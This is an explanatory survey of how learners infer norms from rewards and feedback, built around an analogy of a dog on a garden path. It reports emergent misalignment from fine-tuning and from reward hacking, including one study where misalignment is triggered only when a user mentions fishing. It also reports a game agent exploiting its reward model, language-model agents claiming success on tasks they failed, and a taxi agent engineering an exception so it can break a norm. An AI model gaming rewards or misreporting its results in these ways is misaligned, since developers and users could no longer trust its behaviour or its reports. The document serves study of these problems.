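A language model begins reward training with tendencies learned from a vast amount of text. What it learns from the rewards can be too narrow or too broad in which prompts trigger the behaviour and, separately, in how much other behaviour comes with it.

Shah and colleagues give a simple case in which a model learned an unintended pattern from examples in its prompt, without any reward. They showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression containing them. When the next expression was "6 + 2", the model asked, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering".

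Models can also learn lessons much broader than the training task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without being asked to or warning the user also gave dangerous medical advice and false answers to factual questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce example answers, rather than by scoring the answers they produced.

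In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the effect in reward training as well. They found that models which learned to exploit the grading of tasks in the company's production training also became misaligned in other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reasoned before answering, and that the training set-up removed this reasoning before grading. The same answer therefore got the same score whatever reasoning led to it. After further training on human preferences, some models were still misaligned in particular contexts.

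MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a training prompt that presented the exploit as acceptable. Much less misalignment then spread to other situations, even though the exploit could still earn reward. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made this technique, called inoculation prompting, part of its training of some Claude models.

Bayes' rule suggests why a user's request could change which norm a learner infers from the same behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner assigns a probability of 0.01 to "harm users" and 0.99 to "help users". A harmful assistant would write insecure code unasked 90% of the time, while a helpful one would do so by mistake 5% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of "harm users" to 0.15, and a second raises it to 0.77. But if the user asked for insecure code for a class,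 and both assistants would supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 0.01. Betley and colleagues offered the same kind of explanation for why models trained on the same insecure answers, but whose training requests gave a legitimate educational purpose, showed almost no broad misalignment on standard tests.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational purpose had not entirely removed the problem. When they put the test questions into a prompt that resembled the educational requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

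In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The misalignment extended well beyond recipes but, in these tests, appeared only when the user mentioned fishing, so an evaluator who asked only ordinary questions would have missed it.

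### How far a lesson spreads

The spread is at least partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, before fine-tuning, how close a model's internal representations of new prompts were to those of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompts that are close by this measure may not seem similar to a person.

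Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models misbehaved inside and outside the subject they were trained on. Across five models, the two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, α is a constant and β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Each pair of subjects had its own line, which was largely the same across models. Common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay, mostly moved models along the line, so they reduced the spread by weakening the originally trained behaviour.

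Changing which parts of the network could learn had a greater effect. For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If the rate in the training subject rose from 50% to 84%, a 10% rate in another subject would rise to about 26% with the higher β and 18% with the lower one. But the choice of layers made little difference for flattery, and models flattered users about as often in new subjects as in the one they had trained on.

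A broad lesson may also be easier to learn than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the general solution more efficient and stable than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning schedules on a dataset of risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well with meaningfully less misalignment elsewhere.

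### Do these results depend on artificial training?

Most of these language-model experiments used supervised fine-tuning on datasets built to contain harmful answers, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their own set-up as small-scale and artificial. The results also depend on details of the data, such as its format. When Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples but kept the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

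*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is much more brittle than earlier research implied. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly switch models back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

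These findings are good reasons to distrust any particular rate of misalignment and to doubt that a model acquires one fixed bad character. They don't count against the claim that the training doesn't determine which norm a model learns. If answer length or format changes what a model learns from the same content, then superficial features compete with the intended lesson, as greyness does in the yard.

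Adding harmless data doesn't reliably remove the problem either. Developers rarely train on harmful examples alone, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to answer in a code format. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code reduced the rate with that prompt to 0.41%.

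The Anthropic study is the strongest reply to the objection, because its models learned from rewards in production training environments. It shows that the effect isn't confined to supervised training on hand-made datasets, but it doesn't show how often ordinary production training would cause it.

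## Finding out where the mismatch lies

A dog may step onto a flowerbed for any of the reasons in the previous sections, and the remedy depends on the reason. More scolding could help if the dog has learned the wrong norm, but it won't help if no reward can express the right norm, or if the dog knows the norm but can't see the bed under the snow.

The owner can narrow down the cause with five questions, which follow the chain from the norm to the behaviour.

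| Question | Test | What to change after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Can any reward express the norm? | Search for a suitable reward in a model of the yard | The agent's memory, or the objective |
| Does the best policy for the feedback obey the norm? | Plan with the owner's feedback as the reward | The feedback, or the kind of learner |
| Does the learned reward track what the norm is about? | Score situations that differ in one feature | The examples that taught the reward |
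| Does the agent follow the norm where its rivals differ? | Watch it in new yards, without giving feedback | The range of training yards |
| At which level did a failed attempt go wrong? | Repeat the attempt with more information | Whatever the added information put right |

The owner can answer the first two questions before training starts. The order matters because a bad result on one question makes the later ones hard to interpret. For example, if pacing up and down is the best policy under the owner's feedback, watching the dog pace in a new yard won't reveal which norm it would have learned from better feedback. A good result rules out only the source of mismatch that the question tests for.

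### Can any reward express the norm?

In the dog's yard, a reward for entering the house and a penalty for each step onto a bed are enough. For "always pass on the same side", the linear program from the section on step-by-step rewards finds no suitable reward, so the owner can stop adjusting the treats and give the dog a memory instead.

The test needs a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, and nobody can write these down for a language model. Norms that depend on the past are less of a problem for a language model, at least within one conversation, because its state already contains all the earlier text. Norms that give safety absolute priority remain a problem. A positive answer shows only that a suitable reward exists, and the owner may be giving a different one.

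### Does the best policy for the feedback obey the norm?

To find out where the mismatch lies, the owner records the feedback for every possible step, treats it as the reward and computes the policy with the highest return, as Ho and colleagues did for their volunteers. If that policy goes in circles, a reward-maximising dog will misbehave even if it learns perfectly.

The result depends on the learner. Whether pacing earns a higher return than going home can depend on the discount factor, so the owner should use the agent's discount factor. For an action-signalling learner, the owner should compute the policy that the feedback makes most probable. That policy may well be the right one even when the feedback contains a positive reward cycle.

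Comparing the best possible return with the return the dog earns can reveal another kind of failure. If the best policy follows the path and earns 0.73, but the dog earns 0.59 because it still turns back once on every walk, the dog hasn't finished learning. If it earns 0.73 and goes wrong only in another yard, the owner should look at how the lesson generalised.

This calculation covers only the situations for which the owner gave feedback. Developers also cannot do it for a language model, which has too many possible answers. They can instead sample many answers to one prompt and read the ones that score highest, but this may miss an exploit that the model would find after long training.

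### Does the learned reward track what the norm is about?

A reward model adds another place for things to go wrong, because the agent then maximises a network's prediction of the feedback. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, offer a way to measure what such a network has learned to reward. They distinguish target features, which the developers want the network to reward, from spoiler features, which it may come to reward by accident. Another language model labels each text for every feature, and a regression then estimates how much each feature contributes to the score:

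r(t) = α + Σ β(τ) t(τ) + ε

Here r(t) is the reward model's score for text t, and t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 otherwise. The constant α accounts for the effect of the prompt, and ε is the remaining, unexplained part of the score. The coefficient β(τ) is the feature imprint, the number of points that feature τ adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

Suppose a reward model for the dog gives 1 to a grey path tile, 0.7 to a grey bed, 0.3 to a brown path tile and 0 to a brown bed. The imprint of greyness is then 0.7 and the imprint of being a path is 0.3. The reward model has mostly learned the wrong feature, although its scores are all correct in a yard where all paths are grey and all beds are brown.

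Revel and colleagues applied the method to a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, in which people had marked the dialogue they preferred in each pair. The target features were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoiler features included eloquence and positive sentiment. They compared two open-source reward models, one from before training on this dataset and one from after. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the imprint of eloquence was still about two-fifths that of harmlessness.

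In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model gave the higher score to the text that people had rejected, which the paper calls alignment resistance. The figure was 43% before the training. In 8% of pairs, the model had agreed with the human choice before the training but did not afterward.

Some of this disagreement is not the reward model's error. The labelling model, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. Many of the human choices may therefore have been close to arbitrary, but the two models could also misjudge helpfulness in the same way.

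Texts differ in many ways at once, so Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they examined, only sentiment had a significant effect. Changes in how positive a text sounded raised the odds of a new disagreement by 12 to 13%. The effect is small, but it was measured by changing the texts, not just by comparing them.

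The method can find only the spoiler features that someone has listed, and Revel and colleagues warn that some labels change when a different language model assigns them. It also can't separate features that always occur together. If all the path tiles, and no others, are grey, any split of the reward between the two features fits the scores equally well. The standard remedy in regression is to drop one of the features, but the dog's owner needs the test to distinguish between them.

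### When two features always occur together

A 2026 experiment shows what can happen in this case. It used a simple video game in which small human figures enter from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the screen to the right. The player can make a figure drill through an obstacle or blow itself up. Each time a figure gets out safely, a yellow score bar at the top of the screen grows.

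The experimenter trained a reward model on recordings of good play to recognise the moment when a figure escapes. The model was almost perfectly accurate on recordings not used in training. But an agent trained on its scores learned to blow up the figures one after another. Each explosion made a large yellow frowning face appear across the score bar to warn human players, and the reward model scored this face higher than a real rescue.

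Ordinary play couldn't reveal the mistake, since every rescue moved the bar. The experimenter therefore made two kinds of artificial frames:

- In the frozen-bar frames, a figure escapes but the bar doesn't grow. A model that has learned to reward rescues should give these a high score.
- In the bar-only frames, the bar grows but nobody escapes. A model that has learned to reward rescues should give these a low score.

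The reward model did the reverse, usually missing the rescues with a frozen bar and reacting much more often to the bar alone.

The experiment also included an automatic warning, a classifier that learned to tell high-scoring frames in the human recordings from those in the agent's play. It separated them almost at once, faster than it learned to tell early levels of the game from later ones. Such a difference is only grounds for suspicion, because an agent that had found a clever new way of rescuing people would also produce unfamiliar frames.

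The experimenter then retrained the reward model with the agent's high-scoring frames as negative examples. An agent trained on the new scores drilled constantly, which is close to the best way to play, so the repair looked successful from its behaviour alone.

A reader who reran the experiment came to a different conclusion about the concept behind the behaviour. With up to 720 negative examples, the reward model's result on the bar-only frames hardly changed (0.578 before and 0.597 after), and on the frozen-bar frames it stayed near zero. The model still seemed to treat the bar as necessary and sufficient for a reward. The reader argues that negative examples taken from play can remove a particular exploit but can't teach the model that the bar is irrelevant, because they never include a rescue without a moving bar.

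Labelling as few as 40 frozen-bar frames as rescues worked better. It raised the result on new frozen-bar frames above zero and lowered the result on bar-only frames from 0.516 to 0.191, although the reader had labelled no bar-only frames as negative. This is one rerun of a toy game, so the numbers may not carry over to other tasks. The dog's owner could likewise praise the dog on a red brick path, which separates being on a path from being on something grey, as scolding it on brown beds could not.

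### Corrections that fit no known feature

The reward model in the game could have learned about rescues, because they were visible on the screen. In other cases, none of the hypotheses an agent can consider includes the feature that matters. If the agent treats a person's correction as evidence about which hypothesis is right, it will pick the one that fits best, even if that one fits poorly.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for a robot to detect this. Their robot arm carries a cup and knows three features of a movement, namely its efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and its closeness to a laptop. A list of weights, θ, specifies how much the person cares about each. The robot assumes that a person tends to choose movements with a low cost:

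P(movement | θ, κ) ∝ e^(−κ × cost of the movement under θ)

The number κ stands for how consistently the person follows θ. Engineers usually fix it in advance, but Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it together with θ and use it as a measure of confidence.

Suppose a person can demonstrate one of three movements, to which some θ assigns costs of 0, 1 and 2. The lowest-cost movement has a probability of 0.33 when κ is 0, 0.67 when κ is 1 and 0.95 when κ is 3, so if the person demonstrates it, a high κ explains the choice best. For the highest-cost movement, the probabilities at the same values of κ are 0.33, 0.09 and 0.002, so the best explanation is a κ of 0, at which the choice doesn't depend on θ. If the most probable κ is below a threshold for every θ the robot can represent, the robot concludes that the person cares about something missing from its model. It can then ask for clarification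 or disregard the correction.

In one example, a simulated person kept the cup away from their body, but distance from the body was not among the robot's features. The robot spread its belief over all possible weights, with the lowest values of κ. When a real person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot still found the right weights, though with less confidence than after a perfect demonstration.

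The test can miss an unknown feature if some combination of known ones happens to explain the correction fairly well. This will happen more often the more hypotheses a robot has, and the robot may then need many varied corrections to rule them all out. Bobu and colleagues tested the method only on motion planning with a few features.

A low κ doesn't show what the missing feature is, either. One push on a robot's arm changes many things, including the cup's height, its speed and its distance from every object. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) therefore proposes that the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the moved object can explain the correction. It also describes an earlier method in which the person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above a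 laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns the feature from a few of these movements.

A robot may also know about a feature without knowing whether it matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot compares a feature's value across several demonstrations. If a person always keeps a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances, the distance may be unimportant to them, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that take the laptop into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests led to more accurate rewards than random requests did. But the method needs a list of relevant features, and in the dog's yard it couldn't tell paths from grey tiles,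 because the two would vary by the same amount.

### Does the agent follow the norm where its rivals differ?

Tests of the reward don't show what the agent has learned from it, so the next step is to list the norms that fit the training and find situations where they lead to different behaviour. For the dog, two new yards are enough to tell four candidate norms apart. In the first, grey slate covers the beds. In the second, the grey path runs along the bottom and up the right-hand side, and brown beds fill the rest.

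| What the dog has learned | Beds covered with grey slate | Path moved to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the path | Takes the path | Takes the path |
| Keep to grey tiles | Takes any short route | Takes the path |
| Head for the house | Takes any short route | Takes any short route |
| Up, up, right, right | Takes the path | Walks over three beds |

Neither yard is enough by itself. In the first, a dog that has memorised four steps looks just like one that respects the path. A single walk isn't enough either, because a dog that picks at random among the six shortest routes will keep to the path one time in six. Three walks are a better test, since the same dog would keep to the path on all three only one time in 216. The owner should also withhold treats and scolding during the test, or the dog may learn the norm from them, which would hide what it had learned before.

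Passing such a test is evidence against only the alternative explanations that the owner has thought of. For instance, ordinary questions did not expose the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. A bad result in a new yard is also ambiguous, because the dog may have learned the right norm but failed to carry it out.

### At which level did a failed attempt go wrong?

An agent can fail at a task by misunderstanding what to do, by misjudging the situation or by moving badly. It matters which, because a correction at one level may be unable to express what is wrong at another. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, studied these failures in two neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran both networks on 90 simulated household tasks that neither had been trained on, and one annotator sorted the 133 cases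 in which a network failed an instruction.

| Type of failure | Example | Share of failures in the two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle one of the row | 47% and 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when the instruction is to take the milk | 25% and 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches for the right object but stops a few centimetres short | 23% and 22% |
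| Multi-step planning | Completes the first part and abandons the second | 5% and 7% |

Kwon and colleagues then tried to correct the robot without retraining it. A person watched one failed attempt and wrote a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converted this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system added a small push to match to the network's movements on later attempts. Such a push can fix a movement that is too short, but it can't specify a different target, such as the other bowl, so the team wrote corrections only for execution misalignment.

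On a real robot arm whose base had been moved, one corrective sentence per run raised success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30 attempts in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed all 30 times with or without a correction, as predicted for planning failures. In simulation, corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. These totals include the failures for which nobody wrote a correction. Corrections written by a language model, GPT-5 mini, from the same videos recovered none.

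The simulation figures probably overstate how well the method works. The system retried only failed attempts, and there was no comparison with plain retries, so some of the recoveries may have been luck. When Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts at a task with a microwave, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail. The robot also doesn't learn anything from the sentence. It replays the same push every time, so a new table height would need a new sentence.

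Sorting failures by watching them depends on the annotator's judgement. Another approach is to give the agent more and more information and see when it starts to succeed. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models that control a simulated robot arm. Each task contains a hidden trap. In one, the agent has to put cubes into a box with a nearly invisible lid, so the cubes come to rest on top.

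The researchers took each model's own failed first attempts at eight of the harder tasks. They gave fresh agents the record of the failure and one of four levels of feedback, each including the one before it. Every agent got one retry, and the researchers ran the procedure twice.

| Model | Failed cases | Told only that it failed | Also told the measured error | Also told the physical cause | Also told a repair that works |
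|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 43.3% | 53.3% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 28.6% | 50.0% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 27.8% | 25.0% | 61.1% | 58.3% |

Opus could nearly always do the task once it knew the cause, so its main difficulty was diagnosis. Sonnet also improved, but it still failed about 40% of the time even with a working repair, which suggests a problem with its movements. The logs support this, since Sonnet kept hold of the object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus.

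Each Opus figure comes from only 30 retries, two rounds of 15 cases, so the drop from 93.3% to 83.3% is a difference of three retries. Xie and colleagues suggest that agents followed the prescribed repair too rigidly, but the drop could also be chance. The rise from 43.3% to 93.3% is much larger, at 15 retries, and Opus got the same result in both rounds in 54 of 60 comparisons. The rows don't fairly compare the models, because each model retried its own failures.

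When they didn't know the cause of a failure, the agents tended to repeat the choice that had failed. In 36 attempts at the task with the clear lid, across four models, no agent removed the lid. The agents' own accounts were also unreliable, since they claimed success in 85% of failed attempts on that task and another where the failure was hard to see. Asking Opus to check every condition of the goal raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

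An owner could use the same approach with a dog that keeps stepping onto the edge of a garden bed. If the dog stops once the owner marks the edge with white stones, it probably couldn't see where the bed began, though it might also learn to avoid white stones. If it still steps on the bed while the owner leads it along the path, the path may be too narrow for it. But the owner has to suspect that the edge is the problem before marking it, just as Xie and colleagues could tell the agents about the lid only because they had put it there.

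## Writing norms separately from the reward

A dog's owner can write the norm down in a dedicated language and have a program check the dog's walks against it, rather than hoping the dog will work out the norm from its treats. The program can then generate the reward or rule out some of the dog's choices in advance.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) describes a system of this kind for a simulated robot, Robby, which has to buy a pack of batteries. If Robby earned reward just for leaving the shop with the batteries, it would have no reason to pay for them.

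### From a norm to a reward

Tomic and colleagues call a set of norms, together with the things the norms refer to, an institution. Their shop has four parts:

- Roles: buyer.
- Acts: get goods, pay.
- Artefacts: goods, place of payment.
- Norms: the buyer must get the goods, must pay at the place of payment, and must get the goods before paying.

A grounding links the general terms in this list to Robby's situation. "Buyer" is linked to Robby, "get goods" to picking something up, "pay" to a wireless money transfer, "goods" to the batteries and "place of payment" to the cash register. "A buyer must pay" then becomes a condition that a program can test, which is that Robby makes a transfer at the register at some point.

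The program applies each norm to the whole trajectory so far. Some trajectories fulfil the norm, some violate it, and the rest are neutral.

| What Robby has done | Get the goods | Pay at the register | Get the goods before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the shop | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Picked up the batteries | Fulfilled | Neutral | Neutral |
| Picked up the batteries, then paid | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
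| Paid with nothing in hand | Neutral | Fulfilled | Violated |
| Paid, then picked up the batteries | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Violated |

The simplest way to turn this into a reward is to give 1 once Robby has fulfilled every norm and 0 until then. The program can also reward each change from neutral to fulfilled, but a robot that pays first would still collect the rewards for two of the three norms. Tomic and colleagues therefore stop all further rewards after a violation. Robby can't collect the same reward repeatedly, because each norm can become fulfilled only once in a run.

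### What the robot learned

In the first experiment, the shop had three items, and Robby learned the task from a single reward for full compliance. In the second, the shop had thirteen items, and only one of ten training attempts with this reward succeeded. A robot that is still exploring seldom picks up the right object and then pays in the right place, so it gets very few rewards to learn from.

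Tomic and colleagues kept the same reward but changed what the robot perceived. The standard version received 162 numbers, which identified every kind of object in view. The abstract version received 39, which gave details about objects that the grounding connected to the institution and, for anything else, showed only that something was there. Nearly all attempts with the abstract version came close to the best possible behaviour.

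This version had learned to fetch "goods" rather than batteries. When the researchers grounded "goods" in a drill instead, Robby bought the drill without further training. They also moved the policy to a factory yard, where a slower robot had to lift a box off a conveyor belt and take it to a container hatch. In this setting, "pay" meant leaving the box there. The robot did this in most runs without new training, while robots trained from scratch in the yard achieved almost nothing in four million steps.

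The fourth experiment added two norms about leaving through the door after paying. Robby now earned 0.2 for each of the five norms it fulfilled, up to the first violation, and another 1 for fulfilling them all. With these intermediate rewards, even the standard version improved steadily, though some attempts remained unfinished after four million steps. The abstract version learned faster. In the last experiment, a second robot played the seller and had to accept the payment at the moment the buyer made it, and both robots learned their parts.

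### A supervisor that turns violations into penalties

Many real norms have exceptions. A driver must not proceed at a red light, but may turn right there if it is safe, and turning right counts as proceeding. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, leaves this kind of reasoning to a normative supervisor, a separate program that evaluates the agent's actions during training. For each action, the supervisor does the following:

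1. It translates the current state into facts, such as "a blue ghost is in the next cell".
2. It combines these facts with the norms, which it stores in a logic where an ordinary rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.
3. It uses a theorem prover to find out whether the action is forbidden.
4. It gives the agent a penalty of −1 if so, and 0 otherwise.

The agent keeps these penalties separate from its task reward and learns two values for each action, one for future violations and one for the task. In one version of the method, it picks the actions with the fewest expected violations and uses the task value only to break ties. Multiplying every penalty by ten doesn't change which actions those are, so the designer doesn't have to find the right penalty size, whereas the dog's owner needed the right size and couldn't find it with a single reward.

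Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points for eating a ghost that has turned blue. The norm was "be benevolent", and two counts-as rules specified what violated it. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The supervisor could also block forbidden moves during play.

| Training | Supervisor blocks moves during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
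|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Blocking forbidden moves stopped the violations but ruined the play of an agent that had never learned about the norm. Neufeld compares this agent to a car that learns a road is private only when it gets there, and then has to turn back. An agent trained with penalties can choose another route from the start. But it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven, so combining penalties with blocking worked best.

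Giving norms strict priority can also stop an agent from acting, as with the dog that wouldn't risk a one-in-a-million slip onto the flowerbed. In a larger maze, where the agent had to estimate its values from a few features, the norms-first version stayed on its starting square because it could not violate any norm there.

### Duties that arise when another duty is broken

Some norms apply only after someone has broken another one. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and Neufeld's supervisor can't handle them properly. Suppose Robby is at the register with the batteries and can pay, put them back or walk out. The norms are "pay" and "if you don't pay, put the goods back". The supervisor reasons as follows:

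1. Paying is obligatory.
2. Robby can do only one thing at a time, so paying excludes both putting the batteries back and walking out. The supervisor treats this as a strict rule, which has no exceptions.
3. Putting the batteries back and walking out are therefore both forbidden.
4. If Robby doesn't pay, the second norm requires it to put the batteries back. But the second norm is an ordinary rule, so the strict rule defeats it and the conclusion in step 3 stands.

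Paying carries no penalty, and each of the other two actions carries a penalty of 1. The second norm therefore has no effect when Robby doesn't pay, which is the only situation it was meant for. Robby has no reason to put the batteries back, and it will leave with them if keeping them brings any task reward.

Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates. If each broken norm carried a penalty of 1, the penalty would be 1 for putting the batteries back and 2 for walking out, which is the right order. But the relative sizes of the penalties would then matter again, since the agent would treat walking out once as equal to failing to pay and putting the batteries back on two occasions. Neufeld leaves open whether an agent can learn to deal with such cases without the supervisor stepping in.

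### Excluding policies that break the norm

A constraint excludes policies that don't meet the norm, whereas a penalty only discourages violations. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the reward only for the agent's mission and write the norm as a logical formula that includes a probability. For example, a robot must have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching its goal without entering a hazard. Such a threshold would allow the cautious dog to leave its first tile. Engineers often derive the threshold from the failure rates of a system's parts.

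Makarova and Abbas illustrate the reason for this separation with a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. A reward for speed is easy to write, but it is much harder to find reward values that also make breakfast follow the shower on most days, make medication follow breakfast except on fasting days, and let the person linger over coffee.

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. It then goes through the states one at a time, lists the actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and switches to the one with the highest expected return if this improves on the current policy. It stops when no single switch helps. They prove that every policy it produces complies. They also prove that the algorithm always stops, because each switch raises the expected return and there are only finitely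 many policies.

But the final policy may be far from the best one. In a world with six states, the algorithm stopped at a return of 26.03, while the best compliant policy had a return of 78.71. The algorithm changes the policy in only one state at a time, and the better policy differed in two. Occasional random switches helped, but in the task with the hazard, even with the best setting, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

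The algorithm also requires the probability of every transition. Alcaraz objects that real environments usually have too many states for this, and that the method doesn't cover situations where the agent can't satisfy all its norms.

### Exceptions that an agent can exploit

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, builds on Neufeld's agent but determines violations through a debate between models of several stakeholders. For example, a taxi might stop on a road where a norm forbids stopping. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis are an exception. The police model contains the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exception, so stopping counts as a violation. Like Neufeld's agent, this one learns separate values for violations and task reward. If stopping to pick up a passenger has a task value of 100 and one violation, speeding has 80 and one violation,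 and driving on at the speed limit has 60 and no violations, the agent drives on at the limit.

On a small grid, the taxi learned to deliver its passenger without violations and earned 77 out of a possible 79. In a second version, waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, and the taxi earned the maximum, again with no violations, by waiting until evening to collect the passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were allowed to speed.

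Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent deliberately brings about an exception so that it no longer has to comply. To prevent this, Alcaraz has the agent track whether its own actions made a norm inapplicable. The agent's next priority after avoiding violations is to avoid disregarding norms that it disabled itself. Another example is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when behind schedule. A tram that maximises reward waits for extra passengers and then speeds, while one with the new priority leaves on time.

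Alcaraz tested three versions of this remedy on six small artificial cases. The reward-maximising policy behaved correctly in one case, while the three versions behaved correctly in four, five and all six. The two more successful versions also required the designer to mark which states achieve a goal, to distinguish legitimate reasons for triggering an exception from excuses.

### Inferring norms or inferring rewards

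When nobody has written the norms down, an agent can try to infer them from the behaviour of others. In 2018, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compared two ways of doing this. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that the observed agents seem to maximise, while norm inference looks for obligations and permissions.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little defend norm inference. An agent with explicit norms can justify its actions ("I had to pay before leaving the store") and recognise when two norms conflict, whereas a reward only makes some actions better than others. The usual methods for inferring rewards also produce Markov rewards, which can't express many norms that depend on the past.

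Their learner treats an action as obligatory in a state if every agent it observed there took that action. If agents took different actions there, it treats each of those actions as permitted and any other action as forbidden. In the dog's yard, one walk along the path would make "up" obligatory on the first tile. If a second dog turned back at the corner, both "down" and "right" would become permitted there.

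Scheutz and Little tried this in a simulated supermarket. From 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets, the learner found a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 places where it had to choose. It then reached the baskets nearly every time, without violations, from the start of its own training. Ordinary Q-learning took about 1,500 episodes to do well, and inverse reinforcement learning needed about 50 hours for the same simple task.

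The comparison with Q-learning is uneven, because only the norm learner had demonstrations. The demonstrator was itself a Q-learning agent, trained with a penalty of 50 for each norm violation, so somebody had already written the norms into a reward.

The same experiment also supports the case for inferring rewards. The inferred reward explains the demonstrator's route with two numbers, roughly 1,000 for reaching the baskets and −1 for each step. If the shop moved its baskets, an agent that knew their new location could use this reward to plan a new route. Inferring a reward also doesn't require anyone to supply a vocabulary of norms. Most of the 278 "obligations" were probably efficient steps, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their learner can't distinguish efficient steps from obligations. Alcaraz makes the same criticism with the example of someone who takes the lift to the tenth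 floor, although nothing obliges them to.

But Scheutz and Little found the inferred reward useless for learning norms. Their second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It compares the places that several shopping trips have in common and records what changed between those places. It inferred from two trips that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These rules would still make sense in a shop with a different layout. But getting a basket is probably a convenience rather than a norm, and the rules leave out most of the twelve the simulation enforced, such as not bumping into other shoppers. Because the algorithm looks for changes, it can't find a rule about something that should never happen.

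Inferred rewards are therefore suited to goals and efficient routes, while inferred norms are better for required steps and their order. An earlier method by Kasenberg and Scheutz combines elements of both. It infers each norm's weight from behaviour, and when norms conflict, the agent minimises the total weight of those it breaks. The method was practical only in small environments.

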